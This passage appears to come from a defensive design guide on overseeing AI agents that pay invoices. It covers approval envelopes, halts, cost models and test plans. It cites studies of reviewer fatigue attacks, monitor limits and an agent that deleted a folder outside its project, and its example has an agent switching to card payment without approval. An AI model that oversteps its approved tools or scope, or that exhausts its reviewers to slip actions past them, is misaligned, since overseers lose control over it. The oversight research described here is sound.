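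Some steps should either all be completed or all be undone. Suppose an agent is updating a supplier's bank details in two systems, and the run halts after the first update. The systems now hold different details, which may be worse than both having the old details or both having the new ones. The software should finish the second update or undo the first. If there is reason to suspect that the new details are false, it should restore the old ones. The plan should state which steps belong together and how to undo them, so that the person approves this too and the agent doesn't have to improvise.

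Some actions can't be undone. Zhu and Wang point out that withdrawing an authorization prevents further actions but can't reverse a completed one. If the agent has already sent a payment, the bookkeeper may have to ask the recipient to return the money. After a halt, the person therefore needs a list, taken from the software's own record, of which steps the agent has completed, which it hasn't started, and which may or may not have happened.

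The software also has to show her which approvals still apply. An approval should stay valid only if the reason for the halt doesn't affect it and the facts behind it haven't changed. In Zhu and Wang's system, a change in the rules or relevant facts cancels all the authorizations that depend on them, and the agent can't make them valid again by resubmitting them. A refusal should also stand after a halt, or the agent could get around it by causing a halt and starting again.

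### An invoice run stopped after payment 12

Suppose all 30 of November's invoices match their orders, and the bookkeeper has approved the list. The agent has paid 12 suppliers and emailed each a payment reference. It then sends payment 13, for €400 to Lindner Office, and gets no response from the bank. The agent changes its plan so that it will pay Lindner and the 17 remaining suppliers by card.

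The software detects two divergences, a failed step that may have taken effect and a tool that isn't in the plan. It blocks the card payment and shows her this:

```
STOPPED: no answer from the bank about payment 13

Paid and emailed:    12 suppliers, €4,930
Unknown:             Lindner Office, €400
Not started:         17 suppliers, €6,670

The agent proposed paying the last 18 by card.
You have not approved this, and no card payment has run.

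[Check payment 13 with the bank]     [End the run]
```

She has no reason to undo the 12 payments, because each settles a separate invoice and a problem with the thirteenth doesn't make them wrong. If the run had instead stopped because `find_supplier` had returned the wrong company's record, the same fault might have affected earlier payments. In that case, the software should list every payment that relied on that tool, and she should check them before doing anything else.

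Her approvals now stand as follows:

| What she approved or was asked to approve | After the halt |
|---|---|
| The 17 payments not yet started | Still valid if the orders and the accounts on file haven't changed |
| Payment 13 | On hold until the bank confirms what happened |
| At most 40 payments and €15,000 in total | Still valid, with 13 payments and €5,330 counted as used |
| Payment by card | Not approved |

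If the bank confirms that payment 13 went through, the agent emails Lindner the reference and continues with payment 14. If the bank confirms that it didn't, the agent can send the payment again.

The retry should carry the same identification number as the first attempt. In Zhu and Wang's system, repeating a request under the same number returns the earlier result instead of running the action again, and the software rejects a different request under that number. If the bank follows the same rule, the retry can't pay Lindner twice, even if the bank's first answer was wrong.

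The agent must resume from payment 13 or 14, because restarting the plan could pay the first 12 suppliers twice. The software should give the agent the list of completed payments and reject any new plan that repeats one of them. It should also look up the 17 orders and accounts again and ask her about any that have changed.

She may prefer to end the run. The software should then withdraw the unused approvals and put the 17 unpaid invoices on her list, with Lindner's marked "unknown" rather than "unpaid". Otherwise she might pay Lindner a second time by hand that afternoon, an hour before the first payment arrives.

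## Choosing a method for each step

The halt after payment 12 caused little trouble because the bookkeeper was there to deal with it. On a Friday night, the same halt would have left 17 suppliers unpaid until Monday. Limits and repeated requests also have drawbacks that vary from step to step, so a designer should choose a method for each step rather than one for the whole plan.

### Four questions about each step

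Once a plan has passed the software's checks, the designer can work through these questions for each dependent step:

1. Can somebody undo the step? If so, the agent can run it and a person can check the result later. If not, go on to question 2.
2. Can the bookkeeper state the acceptable values in advance, in terms that software can check? If not, a person has to see the actual value, so skip to question 4.
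3. Who controls the data? If an outsider could choose a bad value that meets the limits, tie them to a source the outsider can't change. If there is no such source, a person has to see the value.
4. Is a person available before the step is due? If so, the software asks about values outside the limits and values that a person has to see. If not, it holds the step, and halts the run if the remaining steps depend on it.

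A step counts as reversible only if somebody would notice a mistake in time and could undo all its effects. An error in such a step mainly wastes the time it takes to redo the work. The scheduling model by Zhou and colleagues, which accounts only for time, places a single check at the end of a 16-step task if each step is 99% reliable. If each step is 70% reliable or less, the model places a check after nearly every step.

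Delaying a step can give the user time to cancel it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends running routine, reversible actions automatically, giving the user perhaps 30 seconds to cancel medium-risk ones, and waiting for approval before irreversible ones. The cancellation window helps only if somebody is watching, so question 4 matters here too.

For question 3, restricting the form of an outsider's answer isn't enough. Zhou and Zhang describe a source that can answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release, but that answer still determines whether confidential data leaves the organisation. Sometimes the agent can avoid the problem by planning its sensitive calls before it reads outside data, as Prudentia does in Kolluri and colleagues' work.

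Question 4 also applies when the software lacks the evidence to judge a step. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that reports "unknown" separately from "violation", and they suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a note of what evidence is missing. When the monitor had access to only some of the agent's activity, blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless runs that finished to 76.7%.

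The table applies the questions to the repaired invoice plan, which looks up each supplier in the company's records.

| Step | Can somebody undo it? | Can she state acceptable values? | Who controls the data? | Is a person needed? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the mailbox | It changes nothing | Yes, the plan contains them | The bookkeeper chooses the search, but anyone can send an email | Only if the number of invoices is unexpected | Approve at the start |
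| 2. Extract the fields | It changes nothing | Only their format | Whoever sent the invoice | No | Run, and treat the results as untrusted |
| 3. Find the order | It changes nothing | Yes, the order must match | The sender supplies the search values, the company the order | No | Run, and list invoices without a match |
| 4. Pay | Not reliably | Yes | The company, if the account and amount come from its records | For exceptions | Limits, then one review |
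| 5. Email the supplier | No | Yes, with a template and the address on file | The company and the bank | No | Limits; skip the email if there is no address |
| 6. List unmatched invoices | She can ignore or correct it | The recipient, but not the text | Senders supply some of the text | She reads it anyway | Approve at the start |

Step 2 can run without a review only because step 4 doesn't pay into the account that step 2 extracts. If the designer went back to paying `invoice.account`, a person would have to check every account. Step 6 also has a small risk, because a forger could include a link in the text of the supplier's name. The software should show such text without working links.

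### A cost comparison for the payments

The choice for step 4 depends partly on cost. The comparison below uses only assumed numbers. It is meant to show which factors matter, not to predict a real company's costs.

```
n = 30      payments
L = €400    loss if a bad payment goes through
p = 1%      share of payments that are bad
r = €1      cost of one review
b = 50%     share of bad payments a reviewer catches
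            when asked 30 times
a = 90%     the same share when asked rarely
m = 20%     share of bad payments the envelope misses
f = 5%      share of good payments it wrongly flags
h = €20     cost of a halt with no person available
```

A halt prevents the flagged payment, and the €20 covers the delay and the work of sorting it out. On average, there are 0.3 bad payments a month, worth €120. The expected monthly costs are:

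```
payments flagged:
    F = n × (p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f)
      = 0.24 bad + 1.485 good = 1.725

re-approve every payment:
    n × r  +  n × p × (1 − b) × L
    = €30 + €60 = €90

envelope, with a review of exceptions:
    n × p × m × L  +  n × p × (1 − m) × (1 − a) × L  +  F × r
    = €24 + €9.60 + €1.73 = about €35

envelope, with halts:
    n × p × m × L  +  F × h
    = €24 + €34.50 = €58.50
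```

The envelope with reviews costs the least because the bookkeeper reviews fewer than two payments a month and is assumed to review them carefully. The envelope and her reviews together stop 72% of bad payments, compared with 50% when she reviews all 30. Halts stop 80%, but most halts delay a good payment.

Now suppose an attacker knows the limits and keeps every bad value inside them, so that *m* rises to 100%:

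| Situation | Re-approve every payment | Envelope with reviews | Envelope with halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The envelope misses 20% of bad payments | €90 | About €35 | About €58 |
| The envelope misses all of them | €90 | About €121 | About €150 |

The order reverses because the envelope now flags only good payments, so the company loses the full €120 and still pays for the false alarms. A tired reviewer catches half the bad payments, which saves €60 for €30 of her time.

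Re-approving everything costs less than an envelope with reviews once the envelope misses more than about 71% of bad payments, and less than an envelope with halts once it misses more than about 48%. How much an envelope misses depends mostly on which values it limits. For forged invoices, limiting the account matters more than limiting the amount.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one number from the original comparison, where the envelope misses 20%. Costs are in euros.

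| Changed assumption | Re-approve every payment | Envelope with reviews | Envelope with halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 35.3 | 58.5 |
| 0.1% of payments are bad | 36.0 | 4.9 | 32.9 |
| 5% of payments are bad | 330.0 | 170.6 | 172.5 |
| Each payment is €4,000 | 630.0 | 337.7 | 274.5 |
| A review costs €3 | 150.0 | 38.8 | 58.5 |
| A reviewer asked 30 times catches 80% | 54.0 | 35.3 | 58.5 |
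| A reviewer asked rarely catches 50% | 90.0 | 73.7 | 58.5 |
| The envelope misses 50% | 90.0 | 67.6 | 92.7 |
| It wrongly flags 20% of good payments | 90.0 | 39.8 | 147.6 |
| A halt costs €100 | 90.0 | 35.3 | 196.5 |

The cost of halts depends heavily on the number of false alarms. A rule as strict as the label checks in *SPA*, which reduced the number of tasks that system completed by almost half, would make halts far too expensive here. But halts become the cheapest method when payments exceed about €1,370, because a reviewer lets through 10% of flagged bad payments, and at that size those losses exceed the cost of the delays.

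Some evidence supports the assumption that people review more carefully when they are asked less often. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. The agents may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of code quality, so some of the extra trust may have been justified. The data also can't show whether 50% and 90% are the right figures.

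In Yan's experiment, by contrast, the people who were asked less often were also less careful. Using the two groups' approval rates in the formulas gives a cost of about €78 for re-approving every payment and about €90 for an envelope with reviews. The experiment is a poor match for the invoice run, because even people in the group with fewer requests answered far more than two each. But a designer who relies on people to review exceptions carefully should test whether they do.

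The formulas also assume that a reviewer never refuses a good payment. With the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests. If the bookkeeper refused good payments at that rate and each wrong refusal cost €20, re-approving every payment would cost €84 more a month, while reviewing exceptions would cost only €4 more. The envelope with reviews would then be cheaper even against the attacker who stays inside it, at about €126 compared with €174. The €84 is probably too high, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, which may have made people unusually suspicious.

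### What published tests compare

There appears to be no published test that compares re-approval, parameter envelopes and halts on the same dependent steps. Yan's experiment comes closest. Besides the people who approved every action and those who set rules, it had a third group, for whom a model decided what to ask about:

| Method | Overreaching actions blocked | Average time per person |
|---|---|---|
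| Approve every action | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model chooses what to ask about | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules had little effect because most of them were set to "ask". Where people had chosen "never", the software blocked all 31 overreaching actions without asking. This supports using firm limits rather than rules that postpone the decision, but the experiment did not include limits on values, arguments that depended on earlier results, or halts.

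Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested ConLeash, a system closer to an envelope. It lets a user approve a tool within a boundary, such as reading files in one folder, and prompts the user again when a call crosses that boundary. They replayed 50 real work sessions with 1,435 tool calls, 291 of which crossed a boundary. ConLeash caught 278 of these, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and a permanent approval of the whole tool caught none.

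Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted crossings, because they used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions, and many of the crossings were ordinary actions in a new place. But in one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it.

ConLeash also made limits easier to choose. In a study, 16 people gave lasting approvals in 46.3% of their decisions when they could attach a boundary, compared with 13.3% when the approval covered the whole tool. ConLeash then allowed 41.9% of calls without asking. But its boundaries can't include a condition such as "allow for today", so the bookkeeper could not use them for her November limits.

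Other tests cover a single part of the problem. Hossain and colleagues used their monitor to block suspicious actions with no person present. With one small model, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. This is evidence that halts can prevent harm while stopping few harmless runs when the software has access to everything the agent does.

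*DelegationBench* (2026) tested whether models request approval when a standing policy requires it. The models acted without approval in only 2 of 600 cases. That is encouraging, but a payment limit shouldn't depend on the model requesting approval.

### A combined design for the invoice run

No single method suits all six steps, so the bookkeeper's approval screen could combine them like this:

```
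APPROVED AT THE START
    The listed steps, with all reading before any payment
    The search words, month, company account and email wording

LIMITS ON PAYMENTS
    Account:   the one on file for the supplier on the order
    Amount:    the amount on the order, at most €1,000
    Number:    one per order, and 40 for November
    Total:     €15,000 for November

Before making the first payment, the agent should ask once about any payment outside these limits and any invoice whose account differs from the one on file. If nobody answers by Friday at 18:00, it should leave these unpaid.

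HALT IF
    the search finds fewer than 25 or more than 35 invoices
    more than 5 payments need a review
    a payment may or may not have gone through
    the agent wants to take a new kind of step that changes
    data or contacts anyone
```

Comparing the accounts is necessary even though the agent never pays the account on the invoice. If Brandt Paper has changed banks, a payment to the old account may be returned or lost. If it hasn't, somebody is sending forged invoices in its name, and the bookkeeper should know.

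Suppose the November invoices are 28 ordinary ones for €400 each, the Brandt invoice for €400 and the one for the colleague's €9,000 printer. The bookkeeper gets one request with two rows, one for Brandt and one for the printer. She phones Brandt on the number in her records and asks the colleague about the printer. If she approves both, the total comes to €20,600, so the request has to show that she is also raising the total limit. The higher limit per payment should apply only to the printer, because otherwise the agent could make other €9,000 payments.

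If she is away, the 28 ordinary payments can still go ahead because the payments don't depend on each other. The software holds the two exceptions and puts them on her list, which is much less disruptive than halting the whole run.

The halt after five exceptions helps keep her from getting too tired to review requests carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated an attacker who tired the reviewer with routine requests and hid a harmful one among them. When the software asked for approval of 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 routine actions. When it asked for approval of 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100. These results depend on an assumption about how quickly people tire, but the same trick would be easy to try with forged invoices. With the halt, an attacker could delay the payments but couldn't overwhelm her with requests.

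All agents working on the invoices must share one set of limits. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the job to two others, which each buy one. To prevent this, the software must check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible operation. If it checks first and reserves later, two agents can both claim the last €400.

The designer could also send a few randomly chosen ordinary payments for review, to check what the envelope misses. Under the original assumptions, each of these reviews costs €1 and saves about €0.76 on average, so they aren't worthwhile. If an attacker is staying inside the limits, each saves about €3.79. So random checks make sense after a suspicious incident, or for a new envelope whose miss rate is unknown.

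### Testing the scheme before relying on it

The designer should run the tests with a simulated bank, so that planted payments can't send real money. Testing the software with prepared tool calls before testing the agent also helps, because an agent that never tries to overspend doesn't show whether the limit works. As Zhou and Zhang argue, an evaluation should cover both what the agent did and which unauthorised effects remained possible.

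| What to test | Examples | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Bad values outside the limits | A €1,001 payment, an unknown account, a second payment for one order | The software holds every one |
| Bad values inside the limits | An invoice for goods that never arrived, a false order, a forged account already in the records | How many get through, and the total loss |
| Genuine invoices | Last year's invoices, including real changes of bank | How many the software stops or the reviewer refuses |
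| Changes to the limits | A direct edit of the stored total, a restart, a new supplier added by the agent | No limit changes without a recorded approval |

The designer has to fix any failure in the first row. Failures in the second row are partly unavoidable, but the designer can use them to measure *m*. If the software stopped 18 of last year's 360 genuine invoices, *f* would be 5%. The designer can then replace the assumed numbers in the cost comparison with measured ones.

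The tests should include an agent that changes its approach after a failure. A bank can easily recognise a retry that uses the same identification number. But after a timeout, an agent might split a €400 payment into two payments of €200, each with a new number. The record of the timed-out payment should stop the first, and the rule of one payment per order should stop the second.

Limits can also change outside the approval route, as one did in the laboratory run by Liu and colleagues. The designer should try to change a limit by every possible route, including the database, the supplier records and the administrator's tools. Before each payment, the software can compare the current limits with the last version the bookkeeper approved.

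Human reviewers need testing as well. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends planting forbidden or unclear requests, then measuring how many of them reviewers correctly reject, how long the reviews take and how much work they require.

The planted requests should be rare. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit may become the main danger when violations are uncommon, and a bookkeeper who knows that half the requests are planted will look harder than usual. But with rare tests, it takes a long time to estimate precisely how many she catches. If she catches nine out of ten planted requests, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. The designer should therefore keep planting a few each month, which would also show whether her attention is slipping.

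The designer should measure how long it takes to stop the agent. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recommends comparing the shortest time in which harm could occur with the time needed to raise an alarm and stop the agent, including when several runs are active. If a bank transfer takes two seconds and the alarm takes ten, the software has to hold the payment before sending it.
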